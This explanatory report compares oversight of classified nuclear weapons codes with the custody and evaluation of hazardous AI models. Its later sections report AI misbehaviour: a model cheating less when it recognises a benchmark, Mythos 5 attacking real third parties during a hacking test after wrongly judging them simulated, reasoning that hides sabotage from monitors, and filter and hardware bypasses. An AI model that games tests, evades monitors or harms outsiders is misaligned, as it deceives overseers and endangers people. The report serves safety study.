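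Every year since 1997, the secretaries of defence and energy have certified to the president that the nuclear stockpile is safe and reliable, according to the physicist Robert Nelson in *If it Ain't Broke*. For this annual assessment, the laboratory directors first report to the secretaries. By law, each director must use a "red team" of experts to challenge the laboratory's findings, and the secretaries must pass the directors' reports to the president unchanged, though they can add comments. The president then sends the reports to Congress. The reports are secret, though, so outsiders can't tell how many doubts lie behind a favourable conclusion.

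JASON has sometimes given the agency unwelcome findings or advice. In the 1990s the group endorsed maintaining weapons without tests, but warned the laboratories not to change the designs, even to improve them. The NNSA later argued, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* explains, that small changes in replacement parts would add up and inevitably reduce confidence in the old warheads. This argument was a large part of its case for building new ones. JASON found no evidence that such changes had increased the risk. It concluded that the lifetimes of existing warheads "could be extended for decades, with no anticipated loss in confidence", in a summary quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

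The directors of the three laboratories expressed reservations about that finding in letters to Congress in early 2010. Both sides had seen the secret evidence, but the public had only a summary and the letters, which were not enough to judge which side was right. Outsiders often end up reading such summaries for clues. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* found "many hints of problems" in a few unclassified pages of JASON's earlier review.

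JASON also needs the government's money. When the Pentagon ended its contract with the group in 2019, the NNSA provided temporary funding. This kept a valuable reviewer going, but made its survival depend on one of the agencies it reviews.

The National Academies publish more than JASON does. For a 2002 study of the nuclear test ban, an Academies panel heard secret briefings on the weapons in the stockpile and repeatedly asked the designers whether they needed a nuclear test to settle the problem at hand. According to Hafemeister, the designers always said no. The panel could then tell the public that a well-run stewardship programme could maintain the existing weapons without tests, though it doubted that the laboratories could certify new designs to the same standard. A panel without security clearances could not have asked that question about each problem and judged the answers.

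Congress has once gone further and chosen a particular dissenter. In 1987 several members asked Livermore's director to let Ray Kidder, a physicist at the laboratory, study whether past problems with warheads proved that nuclear testing had to continue. The director gave Kidder the access he needed, but also had George Miller, who led the laboratory's weapons work, prepare a separate report. Kidder concluded that the country could maintain its existing warheads without testing, and Miller's team disagreed. Both reports came out in unclassified form, so readers could compare two arguments by people who had seen the secret evidence, even though they could not check that evidence themselves.

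### The dispute over the W76

Some of these reviewers disagreed publicly about the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Los Alamos designed it in the 1970s, and the weapons plants made about 3,400. By 2005, about 1,500 of the country's 5,000 active warheads were W76s, and the government was preparing to spend more than $2 billion overhauling them.

The argument was about the radiation case, which has to hold together for a few microseconds after the primary explodes so that the trapped radiation can ignite the fusion fuel. To save weight, the designers had made the case little thicker than a beer can in places, with a plastic backing for strength, according to the New York Times article *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* (Broad, 2005).

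After nuclear testing stopped, officials chose the W76 as the first warhead for a precautionary review by teams from Los Alamos and Livermore. Richard Morse, a physicist who had left Los Alamos twenty years earlier, returned in 1996 to help. He had spent much of his career on laser fusion, studying how small ripples in very hot, expanding material grow into turbulence. He argued that the same thing would happen in the W76's metal casing, that tiny variations in the metal could start it, and that the weapon would probably fail. He was soon "disinvited" from the review, he told Broad, and moved to Sandia.

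The NNSA's head of defence programmes, Everet Beckner, gave a very different account. He said the joint review had found that the W76 "looks like a pretty good weapon".

Morse tried again in 2003, during planning for the overhaul. In March 2004 he and three other critics, all current or former Los Alamos scientists, put their case to laboratory and federal officials at a secret meeting. He called it "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and said the officials would not be candid. Beckner said the meeting and later analyses had given him high confidence in the weapon. In July, days after New Mexico newspapers began reporting the dispute, the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on how radiation cases behave. Officials denied any problem and pointed to past test explosions of the W76 in Nevada.

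The story became public largely through John Fleck's reporting in the Albuquerque Journal. *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (Lewis, 2005) noted at the time that Fleck's reports prompted two public letters, one defending the warhead and one from Morse attacking it.

The officials' best answer was the test record, which is good evidence that the design can work but weaker evidence against Morse's claim. If small irregularities could ruin the explosion, a few test units might succeed while some of the 3,400 production warheads failed. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The W76 Warhead*, a minor design change during development led to an unexpectedly low yield in one test. That suggests the design was sensitive to small changes at that stage, but the designers may have corrected the problem before production.

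Outsiders could check some of the argument. The turbulence is real, and Morse and others had published research on it. Hafemeister obtained the NNSA's list of known defects through a freedom of information request. It contained three for the W76, all caused by production and none serious enough to need a retrofit or major redesign. This counts somewhat against Morse, but the list included only defects the NNSA accepted, so it would have left out any claimed design flaw that officials had considered and rejected.

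Nelson argued that small errors in yield hardly mattered, because a W76 that yielded 90 kilotons instead of 100 would still destroy its target. This is a fair reply to people who demanded perfect weapons, but it doesn't address Morse's warning that a weapon might barely explode.

Outsiders could not see the exact dimensions of the case, the yields of the tests, Morse's calculations or the report of the joint review. They also could not find out whether Morse lost his place in the review because his work was poor or because his conclusion was unwelcome. Nor could they judge the dispute by motive, since officials about to spend $2 billion on the old warhead had reason to defend it, and anyone who wanted new warheads or a return to testing had reason to encourage doubts.

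Outside groups looked for evidence in management documents. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Quality of LANL Nuclear Weapons Programs* (2004) noted that Los Alamos had postponed four experiments for the W76 overhaul and cut its work from four weapons codes to two. This suggested that the laboratory was under strain. But experiments of that type mainly study how the primary implodes, so they would probably not have settled the question about the W76's case.

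As of January 2007, the Nuclear Weapon Archive reported no known further work on Morse's concern. Two years later, the overhaul was in trouble for other reasons. The Energy Department had failed to deliver a finished warhead, which the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported based on information from a watchdog group, the Project on Government Oversight. GAO had published some of the details, including that the NNSA had trouble making a key material because it had kept few records of how it was made in the 1980s. The public could therefore find out that the work was late and why, but not whether the warhead's design was sound. The NNSA finished the overhaul in 2018.

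### An audit with the findings removed

Government auditors have legal powers that JASON lacks, but they can't always publish what they find. For example, the DOE Office of Inspector General withheld the full text of a May 2026 audit of how the department governs its cybersecurity and information technology. The text contained controlled information, which is sensitive but not classified, so the public got only a page of highlights.

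KPMG, an accounting firm hired by the inspector general's office, conducted the audit. It found eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, all of which the department accepted. According to the highlights, the department had no complete inventory of its information systems, had not fully set up a programme for monitoring risk, and had outdated security terms in some of its contracts. It also needed to do more to verify that its offices answered data requests completely and accurately, which matters to auditors who rely on those answers.

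The highlights leave out which sites had the problems, how serious they were, and whether any involved the classified weapons computers. In an earlier public report, from December 2025, the inspector general's office warned that the department lacked a common framework for governing AI and that contractors were checking their own security against outdated requirements, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. Some sites saw new requirements as "unfunded mandates" and preferred local solutions. One could reasonably conclude from the two documents that the problems were widespread, but not that any particular machine was unsafe.

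### Fewer people to do the checking

The companies and universities that run the weapons laboratories employ most of the staff, and far fewer federal employees supervise them. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, published in October 2026, the NNSA's federal workforce fell by 236 people, or 11.9 per cent, from a peak of 1,991 early in fiscal year 2025. The remaining staff oversee a $25 billion budget and, by GAO's count, about 70,000 contractor employees. That is about 40 contractor employees for each federal one, up from about 35.

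Most of those who left had retired or resigned. The agency's national security role exempted it from the government's hiring freeze, but in four quarters it hired 35 people while 256 left, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog post on GAO's findings. The field office at Los Alamos lost about 18 per cent of its staff. At another office, which GAO did not name, the group overseeing the security of nuclear materials lost about 40 per cent. Officials told GAO they had cut back some of this oversight as a result.

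The figures are only indirect evidence about the weapons computers, because guarding plutonium is a different job from checking a simulation. They are still a warning for anyone who wants the government to keep hazardous AI models, because the same agency would need people who understood both AI and secrecy. In July 2026 GAO reported that the NNSA had begun to study what scientific staff it needed but had not finished. The agency hopes that technology, including AI, will make up for some of the losses, but its officials told GAO that limited expertise and restrictions on using AI in classified settings stand in the way.

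### What an AI evaluator needs

People who check an AI model need four things. A reviewer with a clearance could have most of them:

| What evaluators need | What they can do with it | Could a cleared reviewer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Question the model at length, with its safety filters off | Yes, on the site's own computers |
| Weights | Study the model's internal signals, or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities | Yes, without taking a copy away |
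| Training records | Find out what the model learned from and which behaviour its developers rewarded | Only if the company hands them over |
| Freedom to publish | Let other people test the findings and dispute them | Only in part |

Evaluators without clearances often get less than this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had prepared in August 2026. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions at its request. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced better access for independent evaluators. But this time they saw less of the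 system than JASON's members see of a warhead, and the company had similar control over what became public.

*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators test a developer's safety claims from inside the company. For example, they would check whether automated monitors cover every internal use of a model, and whether those monitors would catch a model acting against its developer. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Embedded evaluation would resemble cleared review at a weapons laboratory, because in both cases the reviewer gets much closer to the system but depends on the host for access.

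Reviewers at a closed government site would find training records the hardest material to obtain. The laboratories wrote their own weapons codes, so a reviewer can usually find the people or documents behind a questionable line of code. An AI company, however, might hand over a model's weights and keep the records of how it produced them. A government taking custody of a hazardous model would therefore have to demand those records in the contract that transfers the weights, while it still had bargaining power.

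### What is public about classified testing

The NNSA has tested Anthropic's Claude models since early 2024 to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Anthropic could not write a realistic test by itself because the right answers are secret. In 2025 Anthropic said that it received only broad measures and guidance from the NNSA and did not publish the results. So even Anthropic does not know exactly which questions its model answered too well.

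In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had developed a filter to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests. Outsiders can try to get past the filter, but they cannot judge whether the secret tests behind it covered the most useful information. Publishing those tests would defeat their purpose.

Britain's arrangement is more open. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release and publishes much of what it finds, including its own mistakes. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and the usual safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting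 incident* (2026). AISI disclosed this on 4 August and paused its riskiest hacking tests.

UK AISI then tightened controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Most testing had resumed by October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident on the same day that month. Two weapons laboratories might examine the same warhead in a similar way, but here anyone could read both reports. A government evaluator can evidently admit a serious failure within weeks, though this is easier when the failure involves a commercial model and no secret data.

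### Why a model may be harder to check than a code

Developers of a weapons code can trace a strange result because they know which equation governs each step and which physical laws the result must obey, such as conservation of energy. There are no such equations for an AI model's behaviour. Nobody can calculate what it should say about a new virus and compare that with its answer, or find a line of code that makes it honest. Reviewers can test the model's scientific predictions in a laboratory, as they would those of a weapons code. But to find out whether it would help a poisoner or hide an error, they have to watch what it does in many situations and hope they have thought of the important ones.

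A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a weapons code runs the same calculation whether or not it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a task that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The drop for Fable 5.2 is too large to ignore, although the author calls the work very tentative and it covers only one artificial task.

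A model may recognise that it is being tested without showing this in anything it writes. Anthropic has looked for such recognition with tools that read a model's internal signals. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the signals suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses these figures and criticises the company for giving little idea of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. An outsider cannot find out without the weights, but a cleared reviewer who had them could at least try, by weakening the signals and repeating the test.

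AISI's December report deals with the related problem of catching a model that misbehaves while people are using it. Companies often use a second AI model to monitor the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. In May the institute had predicted that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without effective intervention. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, that some properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

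Written reasoning can be misleading too. In earlier tests by UK AISI, a model called Mythos Preview sometimes continued an act of sabotage it had already reasoned about. In 65 per cent of those cases, its reasoning did not match its actions, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two older Claude models. The institute did not know why. It also cautioned that the models might have recognised the tests and changed their behaviour, which would make the results less reliable.

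Realistic tests can reduce this difficulty. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, April 2026) describes a test setting that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use. Newer models seem to be better at spotting tests, so evaluators will probably have to keep making them more realistic.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In the July incident, Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that when AISI recreated the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise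 evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model seemed to think nothing was real.

Judging by how a closed site would work, it would have one advantage here. With a few dozen users on one machine, reviewers could examine every real conversation and mix in test questions, leaving the model fewer clues to distinguish tests from ordinary work. But the site would lack the millions of customers who run into odd behaviour that professional testers never thought to look for, and would have to find it without their help.

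### Could the custodian misuse the model unseen?

Secrecy could also hide misuse by the government itself. An agency with sole control of a powerful model might use it to plan cyberattacks that Congress had not approved, or to search for information on political opponents. The air gap would keep journalists and rival companies from noticing. This misuse could happen even if no outsider ever stole the model.

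Supporters of cleared review can reply that public scrutiny of a private company is not very deep either. METR's reviewers had a document to work from, while a cleared team could have the model's weights, records of every conversation and private interviews with staff. This reply is strong on technical matters. The Academies' panel could ask weapon designers about specific problems, and Livermore's physicists could study a Los Alamos warhead in detail, but the public debate over the W76 consisted only of competing assurances.

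The reply is weaker when reviewers must judge the agency's conduct. The NNSA wants its weapons to work, so it has some reason to want errors in its codes found. An agency misusing a model would want reviewers to find nothing, and it could define the study narrowly, choose friendly experts or keep the report secret. If Morse's account is right, a critic can lose his place in a secret review, and the public may not hear of it for eight years.

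The choice of reviewers would therefore matter more than the depth of their access. Congress could appoint them, as it effectively did with Kidder, and pay them from a budget the custodian did not control. They would need a complete record of the questions put to the model, kept where the site's managers could not edit it. They would also need the right to send their findings to Congress unchanged, as the laboratory directors do in the annual assessment. Members of Congress could then learn about misuse without the public learning anything dangerous, but they would have to be willing to act on a report they could not discuss with their voters.

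## Which arrangements guard a model without full isolation?

An air gap would keep most users from reaching a scientific model, and hosting it at a secret site would prevent most critics from examining it. Several weaker arrangements isolate only part of a program, or isolate the whole program but release some of its output. The weapons laboratories use a few of these for work less sensitive than a weapons code, and AI companies use others.

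| Arrangement | What is locked up | What gets out | Who may use it | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed copies | Nothing physically; a licence forbids sharing | The whole program | Vetted individuals | A user passes on a copy |
| Stand-in programs | The real codes | Small programs that load a computer in a similar way | Anyone | The stand-in misleads the people who rely on it |
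| University centres | The real codes and weapon data | Published methods and trained people | University researchers | The methods help other weapons programmes |
| Enclave on an open machine | Sensitive data | Results | Approved project members | Flaws in shared software; a dishonest member |
| Monitored interface | Model weights | Answers that pass a filter | Anyone with an account, or vetted users only | Dangerous answers that the filter misses |
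| Managed access to a biological model | The weights, or the most dangerous training data | Predictions, or weights for approved applicants | Approved researchers, sometimes everyone | Others build an equal or restore what is missing |
| Protective hardware | Weights, even from the machine's operators | Answers | Whoever the owner allows | Physical attacks; dangerous answers |
| Results only | Weights, and the ability to ask questions | Selected results | The owner's staff ask; anyone reads | Results that are wrong or dangerous |

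### A nuclear code with thousands of licensed users

MCNP (Monte Carlo N-Particle) is a Los Alamos program that calculates how radiation travels through matter by simulating particles one at a time. Random numbers determine how far a neutron travels before it hits an atom, and whether the atom deflects it, absorbs it or splits. The program averages the results over many particles, and halving the random error requires four times as many. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann developed this method at Los Alamos in the 1940s for weapons work. Reactor engineers and medical physicists now use it too.

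The US government controls the export of the MCNP code because the same calculation can serve a hospital or a bomb programme. The Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes the code. Valentine (2023) describes the procedure in *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)*. Applicants give their citizenship, employer and work email address, and describe the calculation they want to do and its purpose. RSICC checks the applicant's organisation against the government's lists of banned parties and reviews the purpose. Some purposes, such as helping foreigners enrich uranium or make heavy water, need permission from the Secretary of Energy. Military uses are restricted or prohibited unless the US government directly supports the work.

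An MCNP licence covers one person and ends when that person leaves the organisation. If someone installs MCNP on a shared computer, its administrators need licences too. US citizens may ask for the source code, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How To Get The MCNP Code* advises everyone else to request only the finished program, to avoid delays. A well-prepared student request typically takes two weeks, compared with five or six months for a Q clearance.

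Citizens of many countries need a special authorisation before RSICC can send them anything. RSICC offers them a secure cloud server, which presumably lets them run the code without receiving a copy.

RSICC distributed more than 26,000 copies of MCNP between 2010 and early 2024, according to *Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC)* (Valentine, 2024). Of a slightly smaller total given in Valentine (2023), more than 27 per cent went abroad and about half went to American universities and bodies that RSICC's sponsors support. The arrangement is still in use. Los Alamos National Laboratory made version 6.3.1 available through RSICC in September 2025, and in April 2026 RSICC was still publishing rules on licences and statements of purpose, and guidance for commercial clouds.

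It is harder to say how well the licence works. RSICC reports sending out more than 150,000 packages of all kinds "without issue", but in the same presentation Valentine says that federal investigators, including the FBI, have used its records in several investigations of customers. Oak Ridge would have no record of a user secretly passing on a copy. The Federation of American Scientists lists a 2002 conference paper in which Iranian researchers checked their results against MCNP-4B, an earlier version. They may have had a copy or used someone else's published output.

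The government has apparently relaxed its restrictions on the manual for MCNP, a Los Alamos National Laboratory code. An old page from the laboratory records that an export control office ordered the manual off all public websites in November 2001. The Department of Energy's public research library now lists the laboratory's *MCNP® Code Version 6.3.1 Theory & User Manual*.

A leaked copy of MCNP is tolerable partly because its user, like the user of a weapons code, must already know what to simulate. A thief would need to know much less to use a hazardous AI model, so even a very reliable licence would fail at this scale. If each of 26,000 copies had a one in 10,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9999^26,000, or about 93 per cent. With 40 copies, it would be 0.4 per cent. Licensed copies therefore suit a model whose leak would be no more than a nuisance,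 or one with very few users.

### Stand-ins for chip makers and open problems for universities

A chip maker that wants to sell the laboratories a supercomputer has to know how a weapons code would use the processors and memory, but most of its engineers are not allowed to see such a code. The laboratories therefore publish proxy applications, small programs that imitate one aspect of a large code.

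Livermore's LULESH, for example, calculates only a simple blast wave with a known answer. It is useful to engineers because it moves data between memory and processor much as a full hydrodynamics code does. Los Alamos's SNAP imitates a radiation transport code called PARTISN. It performs a similar number of operations on data arranged in a similar way, but the equation it solves has no physical meaning, so an engineer can speed it up without learning anything about radiation or weapons.

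A chip tuned for the stand-in may perform poorly on the real weapons code. That code runs several kinds of physics together, and a delay may arise only when they interact. Laboratory staff with clearances have to compare the two and correct the stand-in when it no longer matches the real code.

The owner of a hazardous model could give chip makers a model of the same size and layout filled with random weights. It would do nearly the same arithmetic but contain none of the original's knowledge. The match would be imperfect, because many large models send each word through only a few of their internal sections, and random weights would distribute the words differently among them. The layout may also be a trade secret. Still, this is a cheap way to get outside help with hardware without giving anyone access to dangerous answers.

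The weapons programme goes to universities for help with science. The Department of Energy says multi-year partnerships with universities have been a feature of ASC since it began in the 1990s. In 1997 the department set up five centres, each working on a large unclassified problem that needed methods similar to those used in weapons simulations. The University of Chicago studied exploding stars, in which turbulence and thermonuclear burning interact. The University of Utah studied what happens when a fire reaches a container of explosives. The department chose nine centres in a later round in 2020.

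The universities publish their results, and the laboratories can add anything useful to their own codes. Doctoral students from the centres spend at least ten weeks at a weapons laboratory, which also helps the laboratories recruit. Chicago's code, FLASH, spread to astronomers and plasma physicists who had no connection with weapons.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that then had a programme on nuclear issues, objected in 1998 that the centres were drawing universities into weapons research and could help other countries' weapons programmes. It had a point, because the government chose the problems for their similarity to weapons physics. But simulating an exploding star doesn't reveal the dimensions of a warhead, and weapons designers in another country would still lack the test data to check their codes against.

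Universities could contribute to a closed AI site in the same way. They would develop tests and safeguards on a harmless model, and the site's staff would then apply them to the dangerous one. A method that works on the harmless model may fail on the dangerous one, and the universities might never learn why.

### Private data on an open supercomputer

Medical records pose the opposite problem to MCNP, because the records must stay private while the programs that analyse them can be public. Oak Ridge built a framework called CITADEL so that researchers could process them on Summit, a supercomputer that otherwise served open science. The laboratory retired Summit in 2024 and offers the same service on its successor, Frontier.

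Members of an approved project log in through separate entry computers, from network addresses the centre has approved, and keep their data in separate storage. Their calculations run on the same racks that open projects use. For example, researchers working with the Department of Veterans Affairs have used Oak Ridge's machines to look for links between veterans' genes and their illnesses, and can publish the links they find but not the veterans' records.

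With CITADEL, Oak Ridge can give a protected project thousands of processors for an afternoon and then return them to other users, so it needs no second supercomputer. Livermore had to buy Tuolumne to keep a machine for open work. CITADEL's separation depends on software and on staff who look after both protected and open work, whereas Sandia's Red Storm had a physical gap between its two sides.

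This is probably good enough for health data, because a thief who wanted patient records could find easier places to steal them. It looks much less suitable for the weights of a hazardous model. A foreign state might spend years trying to get them, and a single flaw in the shared software could be enough. Such an enclave would be more useful for protecting the data of the model's users. A hospital could keep its records in one, run a model on them there, and take out only the findings.

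### Questions through a filter

AI companies already guard most of their best models with a monitored interface. The weights stay on servers the company owns or rents, and users send questions over the internet. Filters screen each question and answer, block what looks dangerous, and keep a record that staff can examine later. The company can quickly improve the filters and close the accounts of people who abuse the service, but it can do neither once it has handed out the weights.

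Filters have improved, but determined people get past them. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that automated attempts to extract dangerous answers succeeded 86 per cent of the time without its new filters and 4.4 per cent of the time with them. It then invited the public to try to get past the filters, and four people completed all eight stages of the challenge.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and that a filter misses 4 per cent of these and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the harmless ones. It will catch 96 dangerous conversations but also flag about 40,000 harmless ones, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 400 flagged conversations to find each dangerous one. A company with hundreds of millions of users must either leave this review to more software or block many legitimate scientists.

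Limiting access to vetted users leaves few enough false alarms for people to check. The 40 users imagined earlier, who ask a total of 2,000 questions a day, would produce about 80 false alarms daily. Two people could read those and call the scientist who asked when a question puzzled them. OpenAI took a step in this direction in 2026, when it first offered GPT-5.6 only to users the US government had selected.

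"Restricted release" often refers both to letting vetted users query a model and to giving them its weights, but the owner can revoke only query access. RSICC can refuse a customer's next request, but it cannot remove MCNP from a laboratory in another country. The owner of a monitored model can withdraw access within minutes. However, the weights are still only as secure as the company that holds them, and outsiders can train their own models on the answers. Vetting would make this copying harder, because anyone attempting it would need many approved users to collect enough answers.

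### Biological models on application

Developers of biological models have tried several kinds of managed access, for commercial reasons as well as safety. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. When the company announced it in May 2024, outsiders could use it only through a website with a daily limit. Many scientists protested that they could not check or build on the work without running the program themselves. In November the company published the code and began giving the weights to academics who applied and agreed not to use them commercially.

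By then other groups were building open models of the same kind. Boltz-1, from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came out that same month with accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, and anyone could download it. The restriction had protected DeepMind's lead for about half a year, and it would have protected the public for about as long if AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried another method with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. It released the weights publicly in 2025 but had excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data, so that the model would be poor at designing them. The protection is weak because the missing genomes are in public databases. Researchers later restored some of the ability by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. Excluding data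 works better when the data are secret, as records of nuclear tests are.

### Hardware that hides the weights

A company that runs its model on rented computers has to trust the people who operate them. Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The weights arrive encrypted, and the processor decrypts them only inside a protected area that the machine's own administrators cannot read. Before the company sends the key, the chip must produce a signed statement of which program it is running. If someone has altered the program, the statement will not match the one the company expects, and the company will not send the key.

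The specialists consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked this fourth among the most important priorities in AI security. A tamper-proof device to hold the weights, called a "secure weight module", ranked eighth. Neither is among the six priorities they considered most cost-effective, perhaps because new hardware is slow and expensive to develop.

The protected areas in today's processors are not secure against an attacker with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read traffic between a processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge the signed statements this protection depends on, including those used with Nvidia's AI chips. Such hardware still helps against a remote intruder or a curious administrator,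 and a locked room would make the physical attack harder.

A weight module could also limit how fast data leaves it. If its only exit carried 1,000 characters a second, which is faster than anyone can read, a thief would need about 32 years to copy out a one-terabyte model. Dangerous answers would still get out, so a filter or reviewer would also need to check the output.

### The model stays in and its proofs come out

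In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI kept a model private but published the model's results. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that training began on 28 August. By 21 September, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems or groups of related results. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of the most expensive version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Outsiders got the papers, ten summaries of the model's reasoning and some statistics,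 but could not ask the model questions.

About 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A Lean proof spells out each step fully enough for a fairly small program to confirm that it follows from the previous ones. This eases the problem that no mathematician can personally check every result that others rely on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Such checking matters even more when outsiders cannot examine the model that wrote the proof, because the proof's correctness does not depend on whether the model was careless or even hostile.

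The next day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. A person can easily miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected more errors would turn up.

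A reader still has to find out what the computer checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes the example false. Lean accepts the example as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it.

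Xena found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not said otherwise. For most of the remaining theorems, a specialist can fairly easily compare the Lean statement with the paper's. But a matching statement and code that compiles are only the first two of four tests that the post sets out, and they matter most when an AI wrote the code. Nobody has yet completed all four for many of the OpenAI papers, though the blog's author has no reason to expect failures. Until all four are complete, Lean code is a good sign that a result is right, but not conclusive evidence.

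Compiling code from an AI model can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and a blogger who tried to check it ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Before compiling the proof, he put it in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, because code written by an AI could in theory delete his files. Anyone who receives software from a hazardous model should take the same precaution.

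AGMAI, an independent advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, received more than 600 replies when it asked colleagues how companies should publish AI-generated mathematics. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the group asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that others cannot use. Constantin reports that the group also warns of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. If companies run such tests anyway, the group wants them to publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the cost and the number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve.

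These requests are sensible for a harmless model, but some would conflict with security for a hazardous one, because prompts and reasoning help rivals copy a model's abilities. The number of failures reveals little and would still be worth publishing, because without it readers can't tell whether a company's successes came from a reliable system or from lucky guesses.

OpenAI did not present the October release as a way to contain a dangerous model, and said it was working to release the model responsibly. It had done something similar in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which used an internal version of Astra. It released GPT-6 Astra to the public the following month, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). The idea that this arrangement could guard a hazardous model for years is an inference from these cases.

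### Why experiments and dangerous results are harder

Few scientific results are like proofs, which contain everything a reader needs to check them and are far easier to check than to find. If a closed model lists 200 molecules that should block an enzyme, a chemist has to make and test them to find out whether the list is right. At $5,000 each, that would cost $1 million, whether the list was good or full of mistakes.

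A scientist would also want to go back to the model when a molecule fails, because the failure is informative and she could ask what to try next. If she receives only results, she has to wait for the model's owner to take an interest in her problem again. This matters less in mathematics, where a finished proof needs no further help from the model, although mathematicians would like to question it too.

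A site could reduce this problem by publishing its model's predictions before anyone runs the experiments. If 80 of its first 100 predictions in some field came true, chemists would know roughly how far to trust the next hundred. The record would offer reassurance about honest errors, but it would be weaker evidence that the model wouldn't deliberately mislead its users on the few questions that mattered most.

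Some results are dangerous because they are correct. The unreleased models that found weaknesses in encryption presumably produced mathematics, and Lean could check a proof that a code is breakable as readily as any other proof. Publishing that proof would show attackers where to look. A zero-knowledge proof can convince others that a statement is true without revealing why, so it might let a site warn credibly of a weakness while withholding the method. However, skilled attackers would learn from the warning alone that a search was worthwhile.

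Somebody therefore has to understand each result and judge it before it leaves the site. The mathematicians' advisory group wrote much of its advice for papers "not yet understood by anybody". A Lean check can show that such a paper is correct even if nobody knows what it could be used for. This is usually harmless in pure mathematics, but a site that released hundreds of biological results at the same speed would not know whether they were safe.

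### One biology model under three arrangements

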